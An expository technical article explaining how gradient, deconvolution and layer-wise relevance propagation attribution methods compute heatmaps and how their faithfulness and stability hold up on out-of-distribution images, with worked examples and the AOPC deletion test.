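# Attribution methods for neural networks on out-of-distribution inputs

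## What makes an attribution reliable on an out-of-distribution input

An attribution method scores each part of an input to a neural network, such as a region of a photograph, by how much it mattered to the network's output. Developers use the scores to check whether a network relies on a feature it should ignore, and clinicians can use them to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. The scores may be less trustworthy on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the network's training data. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, reported that attributions based on derivatives ranked the regions of out-of-distribution photographs worse than chance, while two other methods still performed well.

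### From pixels to a heatmap

An image classifier uses the pixel values of an image to compute one score, or logit, for each class. The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution for the score before the softmax. This choice matters because a drop in the score for "dog" can raise the probability of "cat" even if the score for "cat" stays the same.

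Between the pixels and the scores lie layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron $j$ multiplies the activations $a_i$ of the layer below by weights $w_{ij}$, adds a constant $b_j$ and applies a fixed function $\sigma$:

$$a_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

In most of the networks relevant here, $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A forward pass runs this computation from the pixels to the scores. A backward pass starts at one chosen score and works back, layer by layer, to the pixels. Training uses backward passes to compute derivatives. Many attribution methods also work backward through the layers, some using different rules.

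Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, formally define attribution. For an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ and a chosen class $c$ with score $S_c(x)$, an attribution is a list of numbers $(R_1, \dots, R_N)$ that gives each input feature's contribution to $S_c$. When the input is an image, the list can be drawn over it as a heatmap, usually with red for features that raise the score and blue for features that lower it. Gradient-based methods can score every pixel with one forward and one backward pass. Methods that alter features and rerun the network need many more passes and can take hours for a single image.

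The definition leaves open what "contribution" means. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for only 10,000. Both attributions are correct, because the derivatives measure how the final capital would change with each investment, while the dollar amounts measure how much of it came from each. Samek and colleagues make the same distinction for images, where a derivative shows which change would make a picture more or less of a car to the classifier, but not what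 in the picture counts as evidence for a car.

### Inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution input is unlikely under the distribution that produced the training data. The term covers several situations, and an attribution method may behave differently in each.

Sometimes the images come from a new source but the classes stay the same. Samek and colleagues took a classifier trained on MIT Places, a collection of scene photographs, and ran it on photographs from another collection, SUN397, using only categories the classifier knew.

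In other cases the input belongs to a class that was absent from the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but an ordinary one has no way to do so and labels it as a dish.

A third case is corruption, such as the noise, motion blur or other damage added to test images in the CIFAR-10-C dataset. The original images come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

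Artificial inputs that resemble no data at all are the furthest from the training distribution. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced patterns of white noise that a network labelled "lion" with near certainty. Newer architectures have the same weakness. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, made images that are black except for a few scattered pixels. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, assigned them to an arbitrary target class with a median confidence of 98 percent when only about 1 percent of the pixels were lit. The transformer ViT-B/16 did so with a median confidence of 99.6 percent when under 4 percent were lit.

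Yang and colleagues sort such shifts into two broad types. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the set of labels stays the same, as when images come from a new photographic source or are blurred. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and now works at night. In semantic shift, new classes appear. The selfie is an example of this, while white noise has no correct label at all. The classifier still returns a score for each of its classes, and an attribution method still returns a heatmap. That heatmap can be right or wrong even when every available label is wrong, because it explains the network's score, not the content of the picture.

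A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. A point picked at random from that space looks like static. Realistic photographs vary in far fewer ways, such as when objects move, the light changes or the camera turns. Researchers therefore assume that realistic inputs lie near a set of much lower dimension, called the data manifold, although no one can write this set down for photographs. They use the manifold to describe where training has constrained the network. Sarpong and Commey point out that far from the manifold, the network has had no training and its output is extrapolation.

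"Off the manifold" can mean outside the region around the training images or outside the set of all realistic images. Samek and colleagues use the first sense when they apply the phrase to SUN397 images, which are ordinary photographs, because their network was trained on MIT Places. White noise is off the manifold in both senses, and a photograph with patches blanked out or scrambled usually is too. Some common tests of attributions alter images in this way, so they can create out-of-distribution inputs even when they start with a familiar image.

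### Three meanings of "reliable"

A reliable attribution may be one that correctly describes what the network does (faithfulness), does not fluctuate (stability), or looks right to a person (plausibility). Sarpong and Commey treat these as separate quantities, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

Faithfulness is how correctly an attribution reports what the network's output depends on. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. To measure it, one has to turn that sentence into a test. A well-known version comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Let $\phi$ be the attribution, in the form of one weight per feature, and subtract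 a random perturbation $I$ from the input $x$. If the weights are right, the score $f$ should fall by $I^\top \phi$, the sum of each feature's change times its weight. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The result depends on which perturbations one chooses, and other tests measure something different. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three accepted measures, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. A small example shows how the last two can disagree. Suppose a score equals 0.6 times the larger of two features $a$ and $b$, plus 0.4 times a third feature $c$, and all three features equal 1. One explanation names $a$ as the important feature, and another names $c$. Sufficiency is tested by keeping only the named feature,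 and a smaller fall in the score is better. The score falls by 0.4 if only $a$ is kept and by 0.6 if only $c$ is kept, so the explanation naming $a$ ranks higher. Comprehensiveness is tested by deleting the named feature, and a larger fall is better. Deleting $a$ leaves the score unchanged, because $b$ takes its place, while deleting $c$ lowers the score by 0.4, so the explanation naming $c$ ranks higher. Neither test is wrong, so a statement that one method is more faithful than another needs to name the test used.

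*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which an attribution must predict the effects of interventions on the input, and training must have covered interventions of that kind. If a classifier was trained only on whole, clean photographs, a test that blanks out part of a photograph fails the second condition. On out-of-distribution inputs, this condition would rule out most attributions before they could be compared, so the weaker definition is more useful here. The condition is still a good reason to be careful when interpreting tests that use interventions training didn't cover.

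An attribution can be faithful to a network and still look wrong to a reader, because the network itself can behave senselessly. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, studied a system that answers questions about a short text. For the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" it gave the correct answer with a confidence of 0.78. They then repeatedly removed the least important word for as long as the answer stayed the same. Only the word "did" remained, and the confidence had risen to 0.91. In another question, about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, the gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word. This ranking matched the system's behaviour, since removing the word barely changed the answer or its confidence, but it looks wrong to a reader, who needs the name to know which team the question means.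 Feng and colleagues conclude that the fault lies with the model and not with the attribution method.

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept 5 percent of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images and blacked out the rest. Networks trained on full images classified these reduced images as accurately as the originals, and on average slightly more confidently, although people could see nothing meaningful in them. A faithful heatmap for such a network may well be a scatter of dots. Similarly, when a network labels static as a lion, a faithful heatmap can only highlight patches of static, so a lion-shaped outline would be a reason to doubt the heatmap.

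Stability is how little an attribution changes when the input or the network changes. Yeh and colleagues measure the first kind by max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution over all inputs $y$ within a distance $r$ of $x$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|$$

A method can reach the best possible value, zero, by returning the same heatmap for every image. A map that always highlights the centre of the picture is perfectly stable but wrong for almost any network. Edge detectors are a less artificial example. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) cites an earlier criticism of the field, that edge detectors use neither the model nor its training data, yet their output can look much like an attribution heatmap. Replacing all the network's weights with random numbers leaves the edges unchanged.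 This stability is a defect because a heatmap that doesn't depend on the weights cannot explain them.

Some stability is still desirable. Yeh and colleagues show that averaging an attribution over nearby inputs, in moderation, can make it both more stable and more faithful. But a more stable method isn't always more faithful. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. SmoothGrad, which averages derivatives over noisy copies of the input, ranked second for stability but had the lowest fidelity. The distinction between stability and fidelity matters even more on out-of-distribution inputs, because if a network processes a blurred photograph differently from a sharp one, a faithful heatmap has to differ too.

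Agreement with human expectation is the easiest of the three to check and the weakest guide to reliability. A common test is whether the highlighted pixels fall inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Sarpong and Commey note that a heatmap can match the box perfectly and still be unfaithful if the network relied on something outside it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) similarly found, in experiments with image classifiers and a planted shortcut, that neither a plausible heatmap nor a network's resistance to the shortcut was enough to infer that the heatmap was faithful.

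When a heatmap looks wrong, the cause may be the attribution method or the network. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) describe these two kinds of error as hard to separate. Unfamiliar inputs make this harder, because one would expect the network itself to make mistakes on them.

### Pointwise methods and whole-network propagation

A pointwise method relies on the exact derivative of the score at one input. The simplest example is the sensitivity map, which shows the size of that derivative for each pixel. Such a method can miss a feature that affects the output, as in a one-feature network from Nielsen and colleagues, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the method assigns the feature zero attribution, even though lowering $x$ to 0 would lower the output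 to 0.

Like a derivative, a whole-network propagation method sends the output back through every layer, but it uses its own rule to do so. Deconvolution and most forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are methods of this kind. At a ReLU, for instance, the derivative becomes zero wherever the neuron was inactive in the forward pass, while deconvolution ignores the forward pass at that step and removes the negative part of the backward signal. A method's name is not enough to tell which kind it is. Ancona and colleagues prove that in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, one widely used LRP rule gives the same result as multiplying each derivative by its input value.

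Samek and colleagues call the sensitivity map a "local" explanation and the results of deconvolution and LRP "global" ones, but other papers define these words differently. In most of the literature, including Nielsen and colleagues' tutorial, a global explanation describes a model's behaviour over an entire dataset, and every heatmap for a single image is local. Ancona and colleagues call an attribution global if it reports how much a feature adds to the output relative to a baseline, as with the investor's 105,000 dollars, and local if it reports the effect of a tiny change. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) uses a definition under which deconvolution is local. Calling the sensitivity map "pointwise" and the other two methods "whole-network propagation" avoids the confusion.

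Samek and colleagues use this difference to explain their result. They suggest that the function's derivative at a single point is a poor guide where training has not shaped the function properly, and that methods that propagate the output by other rules suffer less. Experiments still need to test whether whole-network propagation is more reliable than pointwise methods away from the training data and, if so, whether dependence on a single point is the reason. Showing that heatmaps change less on unfamiliar images would not answer either question, because an edge detector would pass that test too.

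## How the three methods compute their maps

Sensitivity maps, deconvolution and LRP all run a forward pass and then send a signal back from one class score to the pixels. The method and the type of layer determine how the signal changes along the way.

The image classifiers of the time consisted mostly of convolutional layers, ReLUs and max-pooling layers, with a few fully connected layers at the end. In a fully connected layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum over the whole layer below. In a convolutional layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the layer below, and neurons at different positions share one set of weights, called a filter. Both are linear layers because they compute only weighted sums before the ReLU. A max-pooling layer outputs the largest activation in each small neighbourhood of the layer below.

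In the earlier notation for a single neuron, neuron $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$ in the layer above. The input to $j$'s ReLU is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$, and $f$ is the score of the chosen class.

### Sensitivity maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w^\top I + b$, where the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the score at $I_0$:

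$$w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\bigg|_{I_0}$$

A single backward pass computes all of them. Write $g_j$ for the derivative of $f$ with respect to $a_j$. The signal starts as 1 at the chosen score. At a max-pooling layer, all of it goes to the input that had the largest activation in the forward pass, and the other inputs get zero. At a ReLU, the signal survives if the neuron was active in the forward pass and becomes zero if it wasn't. At a linear layer, the signal travels back along the same weights that the forward pass used. For a linear layer followed by a ReLU, this gives

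$$g_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, \mathbf{1}[z_j > 0]\, g_j$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z_j > 0]$ equals 1 if $z_j$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This factor jumps between 0 and 1 as $z_j$ crosses zero, so a tiny change in the image can switch a whole set of paths on or off.

A colour pixel has three channels and therefore three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues use the largest absolute value as the pixel's value in the map, while Samek and colleagues also tried the Euclidean length of the three derivatives. Both choices discard the sign, so the map doesn't distinguish pixels that would raise the class score if they became brighter from pixels that would lower it.

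### Deconvolution

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to see which pattern in an image activates a particular neuron in the middle of a network. They kept that neuron's activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and ran the layers in reverse back to the pixels. Starting from a class score instead of an inner neuron turns the procedure into an attribution method.

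Max-pooling has no exact inverse, because the smaller values are gone. Zeiler and Fergus therefore record the position of each maximum during the forward pass. They call these records switches, and the backward pass uses them to put each signal back where the maximum was. At a ReLU, the backward pass sets negative signals to zero. Their reason is that activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a reconstruction of those activations shouldn't be negative either. At a convolutional layer, the pass applies the transposed filter, which in practice means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally. With $d_j$ for the signal at neuron $j$, the rule for a linear layer followed by a ReLU is

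$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, \max(0, d_j)$$

Simonyan and colleagues compared this procedure with the gradient one layer at a time and found that the two differ only at the ReLU step. The switches do the same thing as the derivative of max-pooling, and the flipped filters do the same as the derivative of a convolution.

This small difference has a large effect in networks without pooling layers. The formula for $d_i$ contains the weights and the signal from above, but neither $a_i$ nor $z_j$. Without pooling there are no switches, so only the starting value comes from the forward pass. It changes only the scale of the result, because $\max(0, c\,d) = c \max(0, d)$ for any positive $c$, and weighted sums scale the same way. If the starting value is the score $f(x)$ and is positive, the result is $f(x)$ times a pattern that depends on the weights alone, so every image gets the same heatmap for a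 given class, apart from its brightness. Samek and colleagues describe this heatmap as showing average salient features instead of explaining the individual image.

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained a purely convolutional network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Deconvolution gave clear patterns for the first three layers but no recognisable structure for the higher ones. Their explanation is that an edge detector in a low layer responds to one pattern, while a neuron near the top responds to such varied inputs that no single image can represent them all. A useful reconstruction for a high-level neuron therefore has to start from a particular image.

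Springenberg and colleagues' remedy, guided backpropagation, combines the two ReLU steps and keeps a signal only if it is positive and the neuron was active in the forward pass. The pattern of active neurons carries the information about the image that the switches would otherwise supply. They inserted max-pooling into the trained network so they could run each method with and without switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well either way, but deconvolution failed completely without switches.

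### LRP and the conservation principle

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to divide the score itself among the pixels. Each neuron receives a number called its relevance, $R$. The output neuron's relevance is the score $f(x)$, and each layer passes its relevance to the layer below without changing the total:

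$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j = \dots = f(x)$$

By the conservation principle, the pixels' relevances add up to the class score. Each pixel's relevance is its part of that score, positive if the pixel is evidence for the class and negative if it is evidence against it. Because relevances are additive, Samek and colleagues sum them over a pixel's colour channels, which keeps the sign.

Bach and colleagues use a counterexample to show that conservation alone doesn't make an attribution meaningful. Suppose a linear classifier gives a score of 1 because one input contributes 3 and another −2. Dividing the score in proportion to the absolute values of the contributions gives the inputs 0.6 and 0.4. These add up to 1, but the second input now appears to support the class. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP by constraints that many rules can satisfy, and propose several rules for different purposes.

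The basic rule, LRP-0, shares a neuron's relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

LRP passes relevance through a ReLU unchanged, and at a max-pooling layer it sends all the relevance to the largest input. The linear layers give no relevance to an inactive neuron, because its activation, $a_i = 0$, contributes nothing to the layer above. LRP maps therefore reflect which neurons were active and remain specific to the image even without pooling.

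| Layer | Gradient | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | All signal to the largest input | All signal to the largest input | All relevance to the largest input |
| ReLU | Keeps the signal if $z_j > 0$ | Keeps the signal if it is positive | Passes relevance unchanged |
| Linear or convolutional | Weights $w_{ij}$ | Weights $w_{ij}$ | Shares based on $a_i w_{ij}$ |

LRP-0 becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron without a bias receives 2 and −1.9, then $z_j = 0.1$, and the two inputs get 20 times and −19 times the neuron's relevance. LRP-ε adds a stabilising term to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

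$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shares in the example shrink to 10 and −9.5. They add up to 0.5 instead of 1 because the stabiliser absorbs the rest. A larger $\varepsilon$ absorbs more, and the fraction absorbed is largest at neurons whose inputs are weak or cancel each other out. Nielsen and colleagues note that this leaves a sparser and less noisy map. However, the relevances no longer add up to the score.

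LRP-αβ avoids cancellation by treating positive and negative contributions separately. Let $z_{ij}^+ = \max(0, z_{ij})$ and $z_{ij}^- = \min(0, z_{ij})$. Then

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \beta \ge 0$$

Bach et al. and Samek et al. write the same rule with a plus sign and $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ corresponds to $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ here. Each fraction sums to 1 over the inputs, so the inputs receive a total relevance of $(\alpha - \beta) R_j = R_j$, and none is lost. This holds only if the neuron receives both positive and negative contributions. If all of them are positive, the second fraction is zero divided by zero, and the software has to handle it by some convention.

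Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z+ rule, which shares relevance by positive contributions only:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}\, R_j$$

All shares now lie between 0 and 1, so no input can receive more relevance than the neuron had, even when the contributions nearly cancel. If the score is positive, the map has no negative values, so it cannot show evidence against the class. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) also found that such maps can lose most of the information about the network's later layers.

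### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

LRP-0 is the rule that Ancona and colleagues proved equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks. Their proof works down from the output. The claim is that every neuron in every layer has the relevance

$$R_i = a_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}$$

At the output this is true, because the relevance there is $f$ and the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. Suppose it is true for all neurons $j$ in some layer. Putting $R_j = a_j\, \partial f / \partial a_j$ into the LRP-0 rule gives

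$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, a_j\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{a_j}{z_j}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

For a ReLU, the ratio $a_j / z_j$ is 1 if $z_j$ is positive and 0 if it is negative, which is also the ReLU's derivative. The sum on the right is therefore the chain rule for $\partial f / \partial a_i$, so the claim also holds one layer further down. The argument also holds for max-pooling, since relevance and derivative both go to the largest input. At the lowest layer, the activations are the pixel values, so the result is gradient × input.

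The proof depends on the ReLU. For other activation functions, LRP-0 replaces the derivative with the ratio of output to input, $\sigma(z)/z$. With the hyperbolic tangent, this ratio is still sensible because it equals the function's average slope between 0 and $z$. But a sigmoid equals 0.5 at $z = 0$, so the ratio grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. In Ancona and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the attributions for a sigmoid network were concentrated on a few pixels.

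Biases prevent the relevances from adding up to the score. The denominator $z_j$ includes $b_j$, but no input receives the bias's share, so a fraction $b_j / z_j$ of the neuron's relevance disappears. A negative bias adds relevance instead. Over the whole network, the relevances at the pixels add up to

$$\sum_i x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = f(x) - \sum_j b_j\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}$$

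where the last sum covers every neuron with a bias. Take a single neuron, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$, at the input (2, 1.9). The score is 1.1 and LRP-0 returns (2, −1.9), which adds up to 0.1. The bias accounts for the missing 1.

Bach and colleagues mention that one can redistribute the missing amount among the inputs. Samek and colleagues print the rule without the bias in the denominator, which restores conservation but breaks the link with the gradient. In the example, the denominator falls from 1.1 to 0.1 and the relevances become 22 and −20.9. They add up to 1.1, but each is eleven times as large as before. Two implementations of LRP-0 can therefore return very different numbers for the same network and input.

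### A worked example

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to separate the methods:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad f = 2h_1 + h_2$$

The network has no biases or pooling. At the input (1, 1.9), $h_1 = 0.1$ and $h_2 = 2.9$, so the output is 3.1. At (1, 2.1), the sum inside $h_1$ is −0.1, so $h_1 = 0$. Since $h_2 = 3.1$ there, the output is again 3.1. The two inputs are close together, on opposite sides of the line where $h_1$ becomes zero.

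The derivative through $h_1$ is $2 \times (2, -1) = (4, -2)$ and the derivative through $h_2$ is $(1, 1)$. At the first input, both paths contribute, so the gradient is their sum, (5, −1). At the second, only the path through $h_2$ contributes, so the gradient is (1, 1). The sensitivity map takes absolute values, so it is (5, 1) at the first input and (1, 1) at the second.

In deconvolution, the signals that arrive at $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 2 and 1 times the starting value. Both are positive, so both pass, and the transposed weights turn them into $2 \times (2, -1) + (1, 1) = (5, -1)$. This result does not depend on the activity of $h_1$ and is the same at both inputs.

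At the input (1, 1.9), LRP-0 first divides the output into 0.2 for $h_1$ and 2.9 for $h_2$. The contributions to $h_1$ are 2 from $x_1$ and −1.9 from $x_2$, which sum to 0.1, so $x_1$ gets 20 times 0.2, or 4, and $x_2$ gets −19 times 0.2, or −3.8. From $h_2$, the inputs get 1 and 1.9. The totals, 5 and −1.9, equal the gradient times the input. At (1, 2.1), $h_1$ has no relevance, so the totals are 1 and 2.1.

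The z+ rule starts with the same 0.2 and 2.9. Only $x_1$ contributes positively to $h_1$, so it receives all of $h_1$'s 0.2. The totals are 1.2 and 1.9 at the first input, and 1.0 and 2.1 at the second.

| Method | At (1, 1.9) | At (1, 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (5, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Deconvolution, up to scale | (5, −1) | (5, −1) |
| LRP-0 | (5, −1.9) | (1, 2.1) |
| LRP-ε with ε = 0.1 | (2.87, −0.06) | (0.94, 1.97) |
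| z+ rule | (1.2, 1.9) | (1.0, 2.1) |
| Fall in output if the feature becomes 0 | (1.2, −1.9) | (1.0, −1.9) |

The gradient's jump accurately reflects the network's behavior. Between the two inputs, the output falls from 3.1 to 3.0 at (1, 2) and then rises again, so increasing $x_2$ lowers the output on one side of the line and raises it on the other. LRP-0 has the same jump. LRP-ε changes quickly near the line but without a break, because with a positive $\varepsilon$ the amounts that $h_1$ passes down shrink to zero along with $h_1$.

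The last row of the table is a simple deletion test. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output from 3.1 to 5 at both inputs, so by this test $x_2$ lowers the output. The z+ map fails the test even though it barely changes between the inputs. It gives $x_1$ exactly the value from the test but gives $x_2$ a large positive relevance both times. LRP-0 matches the test exactly for $x_2$ at the first input but gives it the wrong sign at the second. Deconvolution has the right signs at both inputs, although it does not use the input.

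The name "LRP" thus covers rules that can behave in opposite ways. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 is a pointwise method, so Sixt and colleagues count it among the gradient-based ones. The z+ rule is a whole-network propagation method, and LRP-ε moves away from the gradient as $\varepsilon$ grows. Evidence that LRP works well on out-of-distribution inputs is hard to interpret unless we know which rule was used, the value of $\varepsilon$ or $\alpha$, and how biases were treated.

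Two related methods compare the input with a baseline, such as a black image. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies this average by the input minus the baseline. DeepLIFT passes back the difference between each neuron's activation on the input and on the baseline. With a baseline of zero, both methods give the same values as LRP-0 in the example above.

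### Rules in current use

For convolutional networks, practitioners now usually combine several rules in one backward pass. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* follows the advice of Montavon and colleagues, who helped develop LRP. In VGG-19, a network with 19 weight layers, it applies LRP-0 to the top five layers, LRP-ε with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ to layers 9 to 14, and LRP-γ with $\gamma = 0.05$ to layers 2 to 8. LRP-γ multiplies every positive weight by $1 + \gamma$ before sharing out the relevance. It is the same as LRP-0 when $\gamma = 0$ and approaches the z+ rule as $\gamma$ grows. The first layer uses a separate rule that accounts for the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. The combination stays close to the gradient near the output and favours positive contributions nearer the pixels, where gradients are noisiest.

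*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses a different combination for microscope images of tissue, with LRP-ε ($\varepsilon = 1$) in the fully connected layer and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image classifiers, need additional LRP rules. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. Its attention layers compute a query, a key and a value vector for each token. A softmax turns products of queries and keys into attention weights $A$, and the layer's output is $O = AV$, a weighted average of the values $V$. The LRP rules above divide a sum among its terms, so they don't cover products in which both factors depend on the input, the softmax, or the normalisation layers that divide activations by their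 own spread.

An early solution, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights $A$ as constants. The product $AV$ is then linear in the values $V$, so all relevance goes to $V$. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that this ignores how the network computes the attention weights. Their method splits relevance equally between the two factors of a product and uses a first-order Taylor expansion to propagate relevance through the softmax.

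Equal splitting makes the result depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves this with the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If the network computes $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the factors receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, they receive 12, 6 and 6, although the function is the same. The paper also evaluates a small attention network without a softmax, trained on handwritten digits, in both orders with the same weights. The two sets of AttnLRP attributions had a correlation of only 0.79.

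They also compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores, which measure how far the output falls when one token is missing, as in the last row of the table above. For the language model BERT on SST, a set of film review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews from IMDB, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. When they removed many tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant tokens slightly better on SST, and CP-LRP did so on IMDB. These results don't settle which method is more faithful, particularly since You and colleagues acknowledge that masking tokens may itself create out-of-distribution inputs.

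Later work has mostly kept LRP's basic design and extended it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early transformer versions of LRP applied its rules inside the attention blocks but not in the blocks between them. The paper passes relevance through activation functions unchanged, as Bach and colleagues did. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds relevance for each token's position in the sequence. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of elementary operations that deep learning software records during a forward pass, so that a new architecture doesn't require a new implementation.

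LRP takes little compute because it can be calculated as a modified gradient multiplied by the input. An ordinary backward pass produces this modified gradient when the derivatives at activation functions, attention and normalisation layers are replaced with LRP's own factors. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes LRP this way. LXT, the library that accompanies AttnLRP, offers a fast version and a slower one that applies the rules explicitly.

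*HiLRP* (2026) tries to reduce the rules for vision transformers to a short list. It applies LRP-ε or LRP-γ to linear operations, splits relevance equally between the factors of a product, and treats the denominator in a softmax or normalisation layer as a constant. Operations that only move activations to another position need no rule. HiLRP therefore uses the same rule as AttnLRP for products but a different one for the softmax, the step that You and colleagues identify as a major source of error. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules in models that process both images and text. It leaves out biases on the grounds that they carry no information about the particular input.

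## The 2015 experiment on scene photographs

Samek and colleagues compared sensitivity maps, deconvolution and LRP by using random noise to cover the regions that a heatmap ranked highest, one after another, and measuring how far the class score fell. Bach and colleagues had already tried this on binary images by flipping single pixels. The 2015 experiment extended the idea to colour photographs and larger regions.

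### The deletion test and the AOPC

A heatmap enters the test only as a ranking of regions, $r_1, r_2, \dots$, from the highest score to the lowest. Let $x^{(0)}$ be the original image. Step $k$ replaces every pixel in region $r_k$ with random values, which turns $x^{(k-1)}$ into $x^{(k)}$. The classifier then computes a new score $f(x^{(k)})$ for the class it originally predicted. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average fall in that score:

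$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big) \right\rangle$$

Here $L$ is the number of replaced regions, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all images. A higher AOPC means that the heatmap ranked influential regions first. The test resembles the comprehensiveness test described earlier. It ignores the size of the attributions, so two heatmaps that rank the regions in the same order get the same AOPC.

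Suppose an image has a score of 10 and three regions, A, B and C, whose replacement lowers the score by 4, 3 and 1. Replacing them in the order A, B, C gives scores of 10, 6, 3 and 2. The falls are 0, 4, 7 and 8, so the AOPC is 19/4 = 4.75. The reverse order gives falls of 0, 1, 4 and 8 and an AOPC of 3.25. The random baseline is the average over all six possible rankings, which is 4, so a heatmap of pure noise would score about 4. A heatmap scores 3.25 only if it ranks the regions from least to most important.

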